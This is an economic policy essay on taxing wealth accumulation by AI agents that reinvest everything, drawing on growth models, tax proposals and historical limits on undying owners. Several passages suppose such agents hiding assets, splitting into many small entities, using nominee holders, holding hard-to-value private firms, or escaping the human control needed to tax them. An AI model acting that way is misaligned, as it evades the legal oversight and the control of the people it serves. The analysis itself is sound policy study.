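Economists usually explain the largest fortunes with random-growth models, in which wealth compounds for a random length of time or at random rates. Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, presents a very simple one. Everyone's wealth earns a return *r*, from which the owner spends a fraction α of the wealth and pays a wealth tax τ, while average wealth grows at *g*. Relative to the average, a living person's wealth therefore grows at *r* − *g* − τ − α. People die at a rate *d*, and the population grows at *n*. Inequality at the top then depends on

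η = (*r* − *g* − τ − α) / (*n* + *d*),

and the richest 1 percent own a fraction 100^(η − 1) of all wealth.

Small taxes have large effects in this formula. Suppose the return is 7 percent, average wealth grows by 2 percent, people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, and *n* and *d* add up to 3 percent. The richest 1 percent then own 22 percent of all wealth. A wealth tax of half a percent would reduce that share to 10 percent, and a 1 percent tax to under 5 percent (own calculation).

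Mortality and spending account for much of what keeps η low here. If the owners were AI agents that never died or spent anything, *d* and α would both be zero, and with population growth of 1 percent, η would be 5. The formula makes sense only when η is below 1, the value at which the richest 1 percent own everything. A wealth tax would have to exceed 4 percent just to bring η into that range (own calculation), because it would have to make up for the absence of both spending and deaths.

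Jones warns against relying on the formula, however, because a tax can also change the return. In one version of the model, a wealth tax raises the pre-tax return by the full amount of the tax, as in Albrecht's objection, and inequality stays the same. This problem applies mainly to taxes on all owners. A tax on a few agents would have little effect on the return everyone else earns.

*The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2011) models the largest fortunes as the result of luck. Each generation of a family draws a rate of return at random and keeps it for life. In one version of the model, four in five households earn 8 percent a year before tax and one in a hundred earns 32 percent. Families with a long run of high returns fill the top of the distribution, and differences in wages don't affect how concentrated wealth is there. Taxes on capital income and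 estates reduce that concentration, mainly by narrowing the spread of returns rather than by lowering the average.

If two agents started with the same amount and reinvested everything, one earning 32 percent a year and the other 8 percent, the first would be about 8,400 times as wealthy after 45 years, the working life in the model. A flat capital income tax of 15 percent, the model's baseline rate, would reduce the ratio to about 2,600. A flat wealth tax would leave it at about 8,400 unless someone redistributed the revenue (own calculation). If some AI agents turn out to be much better investors than others, this favors taxing their income rather than their wealth.

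In the model of Benhabib and colleagues, the distribution of wealth is stable only because inherited fortunes shrink on average from one generation to the next, after heirs spend part of them. An Expansionist agent's fortune does not shrink, so with such agents in the economy, the distribution would keep widening until a tax or other losses made their wealth shrink on average relative to everyone else's.

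Some evidence suggests that random-growth models roughly predict how taxes affect human fortunes. *Fixed-k Tail Regression* (2021) uses one to predict how concentrated wealth is at the very top under marginal tax rates between 30 and 70 percent, and the predictions are close to estimates from the Forbes 400.

These models are less reliable for predicting speed. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) shows that standard random growth models work too slowly to explain the rise in top American incomes over the previous 40 years. One of the paper's two remedies is to add "high-growth types", people whose incomes grow faster than everyone else's for a time. Expansionist agents would be a high-growth type in wealth, so a forecast based on how slowly human fortunes have diverged could badly underestimate how fast theirs would grow.

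### Rates that people have proposed

The best-known proposal is a yearly tax of 2 percent on billionaires' wealth, promoted by the economists Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez. Piketty (2025), in *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution*, supports it as a first step but expects it to be too low to stop wealth from concentrating, because billionaires' wealth is growing by 7 to 9 percent a year. If everyone else's wealth grew by 3 percent a year, the break-even formula would give a rate between 3.7 and 5.5 percent, which is also above 2 percent (own calculation).

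Piketty compares this tax with three more ambitious ones: the top rate of 8 to 10 percent that Bernie Sanders proposed for the 2020 election, the 5 to 10 percent in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, and his current schedule, which rises from zero to 90 percent. The last column of the table shows how fast an agent's wealth could grow before tax at each rate without outgrowing the rest of the economy.

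| Proposal | Top yearly rate | Fastest growth it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on billionaires | 2% | 7.1% |
| Piketty's earlier proposal | 5–10% | 10.5–16.7% |
| Sanders | 8–10% | 14.1–16.7% |
| Piketty's present schedule | 90% | 950% |

*Own calculation. Everyone else's wealth grows by 5 percent a year, and the top rate applies to everything the agent owns.*

The 2 percent tax would hold back an agent only if its advantage were no more than about 2 points. Sanders's rates would be enough for the agent whose wealth grows at 20 percent while everyone else's grows at 14, because its break-even rate is 5 percent. Only Piketty's schedule could hold back an agent that doubles its wealth every year.

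Piketty defends the 90 percent rate for its speed, not as the rate needed for stabilization. He puts the minimum for that at 5 to 10 percent, and says 90 percent might leave nobody at the very top a year later. He argues that if one person somehow came to control 90 percent of the planet's wealth, nobody should have to wait ten years for a remedy. A fortune that grew no faster than the economy would take about 22 years to shrink to a tenth of its original size relative to the economy under a 10 percent tax, and one year under a 90 percent tax (own calculation). Piketty is open to lower rates and would accept a very high threshold, which could be a fraction of the world's total wealth. His argument was about a human owner, but it applies at least as well to an AI agent that became dominant before anyone had taxed it.

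Plans to reduce existing fortunes require tax rates well above break-even. According to Daily Maverick, the 2026 Global Justice Report from Piketty's World Inequality Lab proposes cutting billionaires' share of world wealth from 6 percent to 0.05 percent. If billionaires had a growth advantage of 6 points, and other owners invested the revenue, a 6 percent tax would take about 33,000 years to reach that target. To reach it within 30 years, the tax rate would have to exceed the growth advantage by about 16 points (own calculation).

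Piketty's use of the revenue resembles the case in which other owners invest it. His wealth tax would raise about 5 percent of GDP a year and pay for a capital endowment for everyone at age 25, about €120,000 in France. In the 2026 plan, owners would hand over part of their portfolios instead of cash, and the assets would go into a sovereign fund. A fund that kept these assets invested would help limit an agent's share of all wealth. Endowments would help less if young people spent them.

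None of these proposals is about AI, and a break-even rate is not the same as the rate that would raise the most revenue or most improve people's welfare.

### Risk, reactions and thresholds

The break-even rates so far assume steady returns. Suppose instead that an agent gains 30 percent in a good year and loses 10 percent in a bad one, with even odds. Its average return is still 10 percent, but one good year and one bad year together yield only 17 percent, or about 8.2 percent a year. A wealth tax of 1.1 percent would keep a typical agent level with owners whose wealth grows by 7 percent a year. Canceling the advantage of a large group of these agents would still take a 2.7 percent tax, because at 1.1 percent a few lucky agents would pull the group's growth up to nearly 9 percent a year after tax (own calculation).

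Human savers may also respond to a flat tax by spending more. Under the 30 percent capital income tax described above, the growth advantage would return to 3 points if they reinvested 57 percent of their after-tax income instead of 70 percent (own calculation).

The human owner of an AI-run company could react in the opposite way. Suppose the company earns 10 percent, the owner withdraws a fifth of its income, and everyone else's wealth grows by 7 percent. The company then grows by 8 percent, and a 12.5 percent tax on its capital income would lower that to 7 percent if the owner still withdrew a fifth of the after-tax income. But if the owner responded by withdrawing nothing, the company would grow by 8.75 percent after tax, faster than before the tax (own calculations).

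Thresholds change the result too, because a tax with a threshold usually falls only on the wealth above it. Suppose a wealth tax starts at $1 billion and the threshold rises with everyone else's wealth. An agent whose wealth grows at 10 percent, while everyone else's grows at 7 percent, gains on the others until its average tax rate reaches 2.7 percent. If the rate above the threshold is 5 percent, the agent reaches that point at $2.2 billion in today's terms. At 3 percent it reaches it at $11 billion, and at 2 percent there is no ceiling (own calculation). A modest increase in the rate can therefore lower the ceiling substantially.

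The ceiling applies to each taxpayer separately. Ten thousand agents with $100 million each would owe nothing under this tax, although together they would control $1 trillion. The government could treat agents under common control as a single taxpayer, but it would first have to find out who controls them. Hidden wealth is a worse problem. If the agent hid even a tenth of its assets, that tenth would keep growing at 10 percent a year, and no tax rate on the rest could stop the agent from eventually pulling ahead.

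## Which tax reaches an owner that rarely consumes or sells?

Even a high tax slows an agent only if the agent owes it. Many taxes apply only to events such as a purchase, a sale or a payout to shareholders, and an Expansionist agent can avoid all of these for decades.

Suppose an AI runs a firm that owns $100 million of equipment and has no debts. After replacing whatever wears out, the firm earns $20 million a year and spends all of it on more equipment. It pays no dividends, and its human owner never sells a share. Assume for now that the firm is always worth what its equipment cost.

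| Tax | First-year bill | Firm's value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, 25% | $0 | $23.7 billion |
| Realized gains, 25% | $0 | $23.7 billion |
| Profit after immediate write-offs, 25% | $0 | $23.7 billion |
| Unrealized gains, 25% | $5 million | $6.6 billion |
| Net wealth, 2% | $2 million | $14.3 billion |

*Own calculation. Each row shows a single tax, which the firm's earnings pay for. The wealth tax falls on the firm's value at the start of the year.*

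The wealth tax collects less than the tax on unrealized gains only because its rate is low. At 5 percent, it would also collect $5 million.

### Why a consumption tax fails here

Economists like consumption taxes because they don't penalize saving. Someone who saves $100 at 5 percent for 30 years ends up with $432. A 25 percent tax on each year's interest reduces that to $302, a loss of 30 percent, while someone who spends the $100 today loses nothing. A 25 percent sales tax takes a fifth of either person's money, whenever they spend it (own calculation).

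Human savers don't escape a consumption tax, either. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to a wage tax and a wealth levy of 20 percent each. The intuition, from Econlib (2015), is that wealth is the present value of everything its owner, the owner's heirs and anyone they give money to will ever consume. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labor, a very high consumption tax would bring people's consumption close to equal without discouraging investment.

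A consumption tax does not reach an Expansionist agent, because such a tax deliberately exempts business investment, including the agent's equipment, and the agent never consumes its wealth later. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on consumption would do roughly the same as one on capital income, because "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed", which is a reasonable assumption for families but false for this agent.

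Returning the revenue from a consumption tax to people in equal payments doesn't narrow the gap between their savings and those of an agent that buys nothing. In the opening example, two $100 million funds each earn 10 percent a year. The people behind the second fund buy $3 million of goods a year, so a 25 percent consumption tax costs them $750,000, which the government then pays back. They still save $7 million. The agent behind the first fund pays no tax and still saves $10 million (own calculation).

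If large investors earn higher returns than small ones, a tax on spending only delays the complete concentration of wealth, even among human owners. Trammell and Patel argue that to prevent it, the present value of an owner's future taxes must be a larger share of their wealth the wealthier they are. An agent that never spends would never owe a tax on spending, so its share would be zero however wealthy it became.

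According to Zvi, the economist Tom Holden defends the consumption tax by arguing that only inequality in consumption matters. Zvi replies that enough wealth soon becomes power. He adds that AIs do not "consume" in the relevant sense, so relying on this tax would speed up the loss of human control.

A legislature could try to tax what an AI spends on its own projects. It would first have to separate that spending from investment, and Zvi points out that many investments are a form of consumption. The tax would also raise little. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government cannot tax what the AI entity in their model spends on its own goals. If it could, a 25 percent tax would raise about a quarter of a percent of the entity's capital each year, given a return of 20 percent and a patience of γ = 0.99. The tax would not slow the entity's growth, because an entity with those preferences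 would buy less for itself and invest as much as before (own calculation).

Korinek and Lockwood therefore turn to taxing capital once AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces. They present this as a departure from standard theory, but it would be a smaller departure from current practice. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, and suggests that they do so partly so that the public sees the economic system as legitimate. Weinzierl worries instead that if people no longer control the AI, it may have no reason to let them tax it.

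### Sales that never happen, profits that never show

A tax on realized gains is due only when the owner sells. If the owner of the example firm sold it after 30 years, a 25 percent tax would come to $5.9 billion. Because the money would have compounded untaxed until then, the owner would still have earned 18.9 percent a year after tax. The delay reduces the effective tax rate on the yearly return from 25 percent to about 6 percent (own calculation). An agent that trades often would pay more, because every profitable sale is taxed, so it has a reason to keep what it owns.

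A tax on company profits looks like a better option, because it applies even if the owner doesn't sell the firm or take money out of it. If deductions for equipment match actual wear and tear, the example firm could deduct the cost of replacing old equipment but not the cost of expanding. It would report $20 million in profit and pay $5 million in tax, the same as under a tax on unrealized gains. With an immediate write-off, the firm could instead deduct the full price of new equipment in the year it buys it, so its $20 million of purchases would cancel out its $20 million of earnings and it would owe nothing.

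The economic case for write-offs is that they exempt the normal return from tax. Suppose the normal return is 5 percent, and a machine costs $100, lasts one year and brings in $105. At a tax rate of 25 percent, the write-off saves the firm $25 when it buys the machine. A year later the firm pays 25 percent of $105, or $26.25, which equals the $25 plus 5 percent interest. The government has in effect paid a quarter of the price and received a quarter of the proceeds. If the machine brought in $120, the government would collect $30. The extra $3.75 would be a quarter of the $15 of rent, the amount earned above the normal return (own calculation).

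Interest deductions can turn the exemption into a subsidy. If the firm borrowed the $100 at 5 percent and also deducted the interest, it would pay tax on only $100 at the end of the year. The tax would be $25, so the firm would have had an interest-free loan of $25 from the government to buy a machine that only just broke even (own calculation). Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment can be negative when firms can deduct interest and write off assets faster than they wear out. They say that even with ordinary depreciation, the two deductions together come close to exempting the normal return.

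In theory, a tax with immediate write-offs still reaches rent. An agent that never stops expanding can keep postponing that tax by spending the rent from each machine on more machines and writing those off too, so the government never collects anything. If the example firm stopped expanding after 30 years, it would then owe about $1.2 billion a year (own calculation), but an Expansionist agent has no reason to stop.

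A company usually cannot deduct the price of land, which does not wear out, or of shares in other companies, so an agent that put its profits into either would owe more tax than one that bought assets it could write off. Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income tax could become the basis for taxing AI entities, since it already applies to non-human legal entities. But its deductions protect the capital accumulation the new tax would target, so a government would have to remove or limit them for AI entities.

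Some profits also leave the country before its government can tax them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which the lasting surplus from AI is a license fee that goes to foreign owners. A corporate tax largely misses the fee, and a wealth tax on residents cannot reach its foreign recipients. A levy in the country where the income arises, such as a withholding tax on the payments, can reach them.

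### Use it or lose it

Taxes on unrealized gains and on net wealth both reach the example firm, and the choice between them matters mainly when owners earn different returns.

*Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two brothers who have $100 million each. Fredo earns nothing on his money and Michael earns 20 percent. The government needs $5 million. A 25 percent capital income tax takes all of it from Michael, who ends the year with $115 million to Fredo's $100 million. A 2.5 percent wealth tax takes $2.5 million from each, which leaves Michael with $117.5 million and Fredo with $97.5 million. If this went on for many years, Michael would end up with nearly all the wealth.

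Guvenen and colleagues find a wealth tax attractive because it moves capital to the people who use it best. In their model of the US economy, replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax that raises the same revenue increases average welfare by about 7 percent, measured in consumption. Productivity and wages rise because good entrepreneurs, who cannot borrow as much as they would like, keep more of their own money to invest.

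If Michael were an AI agent and Fredo stood for human owners, that efficiency gain would be a problem, because it would come from leaving the agent with a larger share of the wealth. With both tax rates constant for ten years, the agent would end up 4.0 times as rich as the human owners under the capital income tax, 6.2 times as rich with no tax, and 6.5 times as rich under the wealth tax (own calculation). Replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax would therefore help an agent that invests better than people do. An agent that earned the same return as everyone else but saved more would owe the same under either tax.

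Guvenen and colleagues warn against applying this result to current wealth tax proposals, because the tax they studied replaces an existing one and falls on nearly everyone. The result is therefore not an argument against a wealth tax on very large fortunes. A wealth tax added to existing taxes, with a high threshold, would take money from a rich AI agent and none from most human owners. When Guvenen and colleagues modeled adding a 2 percent wealth tax to the current American system, the effects ranged from almost no change to large welfare losses, depending partly on what the government did with the money.

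Other economists dispute that replacing a capital income tax with a wealth tax is a good idea, even when the owners are people. *Should We Tax Capital Income or Wealth?* (Boar and Midrigan, 2023) finds that the best mix of labor and capital income taxes raises welfare by 9.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the best mix of labor and wealth taxes. Its model includes large corporations that can borrow freely, so the economy already wastes less capital, and taxing the profits of rich business owners redistributes a great deal. Gerritsen, Jacobs and colleagues find that efficient tax rates on capital income rise as returns become more unequal. The arithmetic of the two brothers holds under both results. The disagreement is over how much the better use of capital is worth compared with redistribution, and someone who wants to slow a high-return agent has another reason to side with Boar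 and Midrigan.

However, a later model weakens the case for the capital income tax. *Book-Value Wealth Taxation, Capital Income Taxation, and Innovation* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2025) finds that a capital income tax has no long-run effect on after-tax returns. It therefore does not narrow the gap in returns between good and bad investors, while a wealth tax still widens that gap. The finding about the capital income tax depends on particular assumptions about preferences and production, and it concerns a tax on all entrepreneurs rather than on a few agents.

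### What the firm is worth

The example firm would probably sell for more than its book value, the $100 million its equipment cost. If investors expected it to earn $20 million a year indefinitely and wanted a 5 percent return, they would pay $400 million, which is its market value. The next table compares it with an ordinary firm that has the same equipment and earns 5 percent.

| | AI-run firm | Ordinary firm |
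|---|---|---|
| Book value | $100 million | $100 million |
| Yearly income | $20 million | $5 million |
| Market value | $400 million | $100 million |
| 2% tax on book value | $2 million (10% of income) | $2 million (40% of income) |
| 2% tax on market value | $8 million (40% of income) | $2 million (40% of income) |

*Own calculation. Investors expect each firm's income to stay constant.*

A wealth tax on market value works much like a capital income tax, because a firm's price already reflects how well it invests. Guvenen and colleagues want to tax book value instead, to preserve the reward for good investing. Book value is also far easier to administer, since tax authorities already have the figures and don't have to estimate what a private firm would sell for. A government that wanted to slow a high-return agent would face an awkward choice, because the base that is easier to measure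 also favors the agent.

Book value also leaves out much of what an AI firm owns. Companies often deduct research costs as they incur them, so a valuable model that a firm trained itself may appear in its accounts at little or no value. The same is true of data it has collected and software it has written for its own use.

Market value includes these assets, but only if there is a market for them. A tax office can look up the price of a listed share. For a private firm, it has to estimate future profits from technology that outsiders understand poorly. Trammell and Patel point out that publishing the details can destroy some of the technology's value. They also expect fewer firms to list their shares if wealth becomes very concentrated, because listing is worth its cost only when the general public has money to invest. Market prices could then become scarcer just as a wealth tax came to depend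 on them. However, they acknowledge that AI might make such assets easier to price, and they suggest taxing private and public firms at different rates to encourage listing.

An agent could deliberately make the problem worse by holding its wealth in private companies whose main assets are the agent's own models and data. No two models are quite alike, and one may be worth far more to the agent that built it than to any buyer.

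Prices can also move much faster than income. If investors raised their valuation of the example firm from $100 million to $400 million within a year, a 25 percent tax on unrealized gains would come to $75 million, almost four times what the firm earned. If the price then fell back to $100 million, a fair tax would have to return the $75 million.

### Paying without cash or an agreed price

One answer is to collect the tax in shares. Faivre and Cen mention a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for an equity tax that would create public ownership in generative AI firms. A firm that owes 2 percent of its value can hand over 2 percent of its shares, so nobody has to value the shares or raise cash.

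But a firm keeps all its money when its owner pays the tax in shares. If the example firm's owner gave the government 2 percent of their remaining shares every year, the government would own 45 percent of the firm after 30 years, but the firm would still have grown to $23.7 billion (own calculation). The AI would keep deciding how to use all of it, so AI-held wealth would not have shrunk. To change that, the government would have to vote its shares, demand dividends or sell the firm's assets. Non-voting shares in a company that never pays dividends would give the government very little. A government that owned much of the industry might also hesitate to regulate it strictly.

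The legal form of an AI-run company could also prevent the state from becoming a part-owner. Delaware's draft gives each such company a single member. An agent that holds its wealth in a cryptocurrency wallet has no shares to give, but it could hand over some of the coins, which would reduce the wealth it controls.

Deferral with interest lets the owner postpone the tax until a sale or payout, when there is both a price and some cash. If the example firm postponed its first $2 million bill for 30 years at 5 percent interest, it would owe $8.6 million, while the $2 million would have grown to $475 million inside the firm (own calculation). At that interest rate, deferral is a cheap loan to the fastest-growing owners. The government could instead charge the firm's own rate of return, and its claim would grow as fast as the firm, much like a shareholding. At either rate, an agent that never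 sells or pays out never has to settle the bill unless the law sets a deadline. Large unpaid bills would also give owners a strong motive to lobby for cancellation, and some firms would fail before they paid.

Under self-assessment, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, owners declare the value of their property and pay tax on it, but they must sell to anyone who offers that price. Suppose the owner of the $400 million firm declares $200 million. At a tax rate of 2 percent, this saves $4 million a year, but the owner loses $200 million if someone buys the firm at the declared price. Declaring the low value is therefore profitable on average if the chance of a buyer within the year is below 2 percent (own calculation). The chance might well be that low for a private AI firm, since outsiders cannot easily tell that the price is too low.

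The duty to sell causes more trouble than the false prices. A company can collapse if it loses one essential machine or dataset, and forcing a developer to sell a powerful model to the first bidder could put the model in dangerous hands. The duty would also help an Expansionist agent with plenty of cash, which could buy any honestly priced business it wanted. The law could reserve the right to buy for the government, but officials would then need the money to use it and enough knowledge of the firm to recognize a bargain.

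## How have laws limited accumulation by owners that never die?

Many countries tax large fortunes when the owner dies. An AI agent that keeps running would never owe such a tax, and neither have churches, trusts, foundations and companies. Since the Middle Ages, lawmakers have tried to limit what such owners accumulate by banning them from buying land, limiting how long they can save, taxing them as if they had died and requiring them to spend.

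### Land in a dead hand

In medieval England, a lord made much of his money when tenants died. An heir had to pay to take over the land, the lord controlled it while the heir was a child, and it came back to him if the family died out. A monastery never died, so land given to one stopped producing this income for good. Lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand".

The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned transfers of land to religious houses. If a religious house acquired land anyway, the lord could seize it, and if he did nothing for a year, the right passed to the lord above him and eventually to the king. But kings sold licenses for these transfers, which turned the ban into something like a fee. Donors also gave land to friendly laymen who held it for the church's benefit. Parliament banned this in 1391 and extended the statute to guilds and towns, which could also hold land indefinitely.

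The ban may have slowed the growth of the church's landholdings, but it did not reverse it. The church was still one of England's largest landowners in the 1530s, when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries and took their estates.

A modern mortmain law could bar AI-run companies from buying certain assets, such as farmland or power plants. Nobody would have to value the company every year, and the ban would be equally strict whether the company's return was 5 percent or 100 percent. But it would protect only the listed assets, and an AI agent could keep compounding its wealth in everything else. The agent could also pay people to hold property in their own names and follow its instructions, much as friendly laymen held land for the church.

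### The Thellusson will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune, some £600,000, in trust. His trustees were to reinvest all the income until the last of the sons and grandsons living at his death had died, then divide the total among certain male descendants born after his death. At 5 percent a year, the fortune would have reached about £10.7 million by 1856, when the last of those sons and grandsons died (own calculation).

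The family went to court and lost, finally in the House of Lords in 1805. In a report on the reform of these rules, the Law Reform Committee of South Australia quotes the legal historian William Holdsworth, who called the will "posthumous avarice". Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 to stop others from copying the will. Topham's *The Rule Against Accumulation* explains that the rule created by the Act limits how long income can pile up at compound interest without anyone receiving and enjoying it. An Expansionist agent accumulates income in much the same way.

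The usual limit on accumulation was 21 years, according to Hogarth-Jones (2016), a lawyer writing about the rule's later reform. Such a time limit keeps a fortune from growing very large only if returns are modest. In 21 years, wealth grows about 7-fold at 10 percent a year, 46-fold at 20 percent and 2 million-fold at 100 percent (own calculation). The rule also covered only wills and trusts, so it never stopped a company from reinvesting its profits.

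The Act came too late to apply to Thellusson's own plan, which failed anyway because decades of litigation and poor management used up most of the expected growth. An AI agent would need no trustees, but lawsuits could still use up its wealth.

England and Wales have since dropped the limit for most new trusts. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* kept a 21-year limit for charities but lets new private trusts save their income for as long as the trust lasts, up to 125 years. At 5 percent a year, money left to grow for 125 years increases about 445-fold (own calculation). Trammell and Patel expect this kind of long-term saving to grow. They think people in an automated economy will pay for better ways to stop their heirs from spending, since a family that squandered its capital could never earn it back through work.

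### Charging for deaths that never happen

Britain taxes most family trusts every ten years. The tax authority, HMRC, charges up to 6 percent of a trust's assets each time, and the person who sets up the trust usually pays 20 percent when transferring assets into it. According to HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, the entry charge and three ten-yearly charges are meant to add up to something comparable to the 40 percent that a family would otherwise pay once a generation.

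A charge of 6 percent every ten years is equivalent to about 0.62 percent a year (own calculation). The 20 percent entry charge makes the total tax much higher for a family that puts an existing fortune into a trust. It would hardly affect an agent that started small, because it applies only once, to the starting sum. If £1 million in a trust grew to £1 billion, the entry charge would still have applied only to the first million.

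Trusts that hold trading businesses pay even less, because HMRC lets trustees deduct business relief before it calculates the charge. Until April 2026, this relief could exempt a qualifying business completely. It now exempts all of the value up to an allowance and half of the value above it, so a trust owes at most 3 percent of the value above the allowance every ten years, or about 0.3 percent a year (own calculation). An agent that ran a business would therefore pay less than one that held a portfolio of listed shares.

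Germany charges a substitute inheritance tax every 30 years on foundations that exist mainly to benefit a family. The tax was meant to stop families from using these foundations to escape inheritance tax forever. StiftungsBrief (2016), a journal for foundations, describes the taxable event as a fictional change of generation. In the case it reports, the 30-year period began on January 1, 1984, and the tax fell due on January 1, 2014.

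The tax office calculates the bill as if the assets had passed to two children, at rates of up to 30 percent. The German parliament's research service classes this levy as a tax on wealth, whereas the rest of the inheritance tax falls on what an heir gains (*Verfassungsgebot der Begünstigung von Ehegatten und Kindern bei der Erbschaft- und Schenkungsteuer*, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). A 30 percent tax every 30 years is equivalent to about 1.2 percent a year (own calculation).

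A fast-growing foundation could reduce that burden by spreading the tax over 30 yearly installments, which German law allows at 5.5 percent interest. If it earns 20 percent a year on the unpaid money, the installments cost about as much as an immediate tax of 10 percent (own calculation).

A foundation that owns a large business may pay hardly anything. Stiftung Familienunternehmen, which represents family firms, explains that the usual relief for business assets shrinks above €26 million and ends at €90 million. A foundation can then ask the tax office to waive whatever it cannot pay from its available assets, which include only half of its wealth outside the business. With a business worth €1 billion and €10 million in other assets, it might owe €5 million instead of roughly €300 million (own calculation). An Expansionist agent would have little outside the business, so most of its tax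 could be waived. However, the waiver requires the foundation to keep up the firm's payroll for several years, which could be difficult for an agent that was replacing the staff.

The larger gap in this tax is that it exempts foundations without family beneficiaries, however large they are and however long they last. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns two big industrial companies, is one such foundation. An AI agent that accumulated wealth for no family would also fall outside the tax.

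### Profits that companies keep

Americans worried instead that companies would help rich shareholders avoid tax. These shareholders paid a high rate of personal income tax on dividends, so a company could save them a lot of money by keeping its profits. In 1936, the Treasury expected companies to withhold more than $4 billion of income from shareholders that year, costing the government over $1.3 billion in revenue, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1936* (1936).

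Congress responded with a tax on undistributed profits, at rates that rose with the share of income a company kept. A company paid 7 percent on retained profits up to a tenth of its income, and the rate reached 27 percent on anything retained beyond 60 percent. A company that paid no dividends owed 20.5 percent of its income (own calculation), on top of ordinary corporate tax.

This law comes closest of any in this history to a tax on the reinvestment rate itself. It would have reached about two thirds of the 30 percent break-even rate in the two-fund example.

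Companies paid larger dividends while the undistributed profits tax was in force, but business leaders blamed it for the recession of 1937, and critics complained that it was hardest on small, growing firms that could not easily borrow. Congress cut the tax to almost nothing in 1938 and let it lapse after 1939. The complaint about growth was a serious objection to taxing ordinary firms, but for someone who wanted to slow an Expansionist agent, that effect would be the purpose of the tax.

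The older accumulated earnings tax is still in force. It takes 20 percent of the profits that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business to help its shareholders avoid personal tax. Companies do not calculate the tax themselves, so the Internal Revenue Service has to raise it in an audit and argue about what the business needed. Under Treasury regulations, genuine expansion counts as a reasonable need. An AI agent could therefore avoid the tax by spending all its profits on new data centers, though a firm that left its profits in a bank account might have to pay.

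### Foundations and universities

Private foundations in the US must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. Congress passed the first version of this rule in 1969, when donors were taking tax deductions for gifts that foundations then kept invested, and little of the money reached charities. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and 100 percent if it still doesn't make the payments.

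The original version was stricter. Until 1981, a foundation had to give away all its net income if that exceeded the minimum percentage. Net income excluded long-term capital gains, so a foundation could still grow if its shares rose, but earning more interest or dividends did not help it grow faster. Under the present rule, a foundation can keep any return above 5 percent invested.

Trammell and Patel warn that in a fully automated economy, where returns will probably be many times higher than 5 percent, the 5 percent minimum that foundations must give away will be "close to meaningless" unless someone raises it. They add that foundations can already get around much of it. At today's returns, though, the rule limits growth more than any of the periodic charges. An agent that earned 10 percent and had to give away 5 percent of its wealth would grow by 5 percent a year, while owners who reinvested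 70 percent of the same return would grow by 7 percent. The agent would grow faster than those owners only if returns rose above about 16.7 percent. At a return of 100 percent, it would grow by 95 percent a year and they would grow by 70 percent (own calculations).

An endowment can pay out about 5 percent and still grow quickly in a very good year, as Harvard's latest results show. Universities are not subject to the foundation rule, but Harvard aims to pay out about that share of its endowment. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports that the endowment returned 27.1 percent in the year to June 2026. It distributed $2.6 billion to the university and still grew by more than $11 billion, to nearly $68 billion. Such years are rare, and the average annual return over the past nine years was 11.4 percent.

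In 2025, Congress replaced the flat 1.4 percent tax on rich universities' investment income with rates of 1.4, 4 or 8 percent, depending on the endowment per student. The threshold for the top rate is $2 million per student, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The House of Representatives had voted for a maximum of 21 percent, according to Troutman (2025), another law firm. Private foundations pay only 1.39 percent, according to Western CPE, a training company for accountants.

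The tax applies to interest, dividends and realized gains. Harvard University's *FAQs* estimate that the 8 percent rate will cost about $300 million a year, or between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of the endowment's value. The amount will vary a lot. If the new rate had applied to the endowment's income in 2026, an unusually good year, the bill would have been about $1 billion, still only around 7 percent of the endowment's gain (own calculation from Blonigen and Lee's figures).

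Where the money for the tax comes from matters more for compounding. Harvard plans to keep its total payout at about 5 percent and pay the tax out of that, leaving roughly 4.5 to 4.75 percent for research, teaching and financial aid. The endowment would then grow about as fast as before. A tax aimed at a large fortune can thus reduce its owner's spending instead. The same could happen with an AI-run company if its human owner took out less money to compensate for a tax. An agent that spends nothing could not offset the tax this way, so the whole bill would slow its growth.

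The College Fix's *Trump endowment tax pays off for poorer students* (2026) reports on a more favorable view, an opinion piece in which James Murphy and Ryan Cieslikowski argue that the tax is pushing colleges to offer more financial aid. One possible reason is that the tax applies only to institutions with more than 3,000 tuition-paying students, so a college just above that number could avoid it by making tuition free for some of them. Harvard is too far above the threshold to do this, so the two accounts are compatible. The example also shows how much a tax can achieve through its exemptions if the cheapest way to avoid it is to give people money.

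Congress also anticipated less desirable ways of avoiding the tax. The law can count the assets of related organizations as the university's own, and it orders the Treasury to write rules against restructuring an endowment to avoid the tax, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes. A tax on AI agents would need similar rules, because an agent can set up a new company far more easily than a university can.

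The next table applies these rules to an Expansionist agent. All owners earn the same return. The other owners reinvest 70 percent of it and owe nothing.

| Rule | Growth advantage at a 10% return | Growth advantage at a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| British trusts: 6% of assets every 10 years | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| US endowments: 8% of income | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German family foundations: 30% of assets every 30 years | 1.7 | 4.6 |
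| US companies, 1936: 20.5% of income | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| US foundations: 5% of assets paid out | −2.0 | 1.0 |

*Own calculation, at the highest rates and without reliefs or installments. The periodic charges appear as their yearly equivalents. The agent realizes all its income every year, and the money it pays out leaves its control.*

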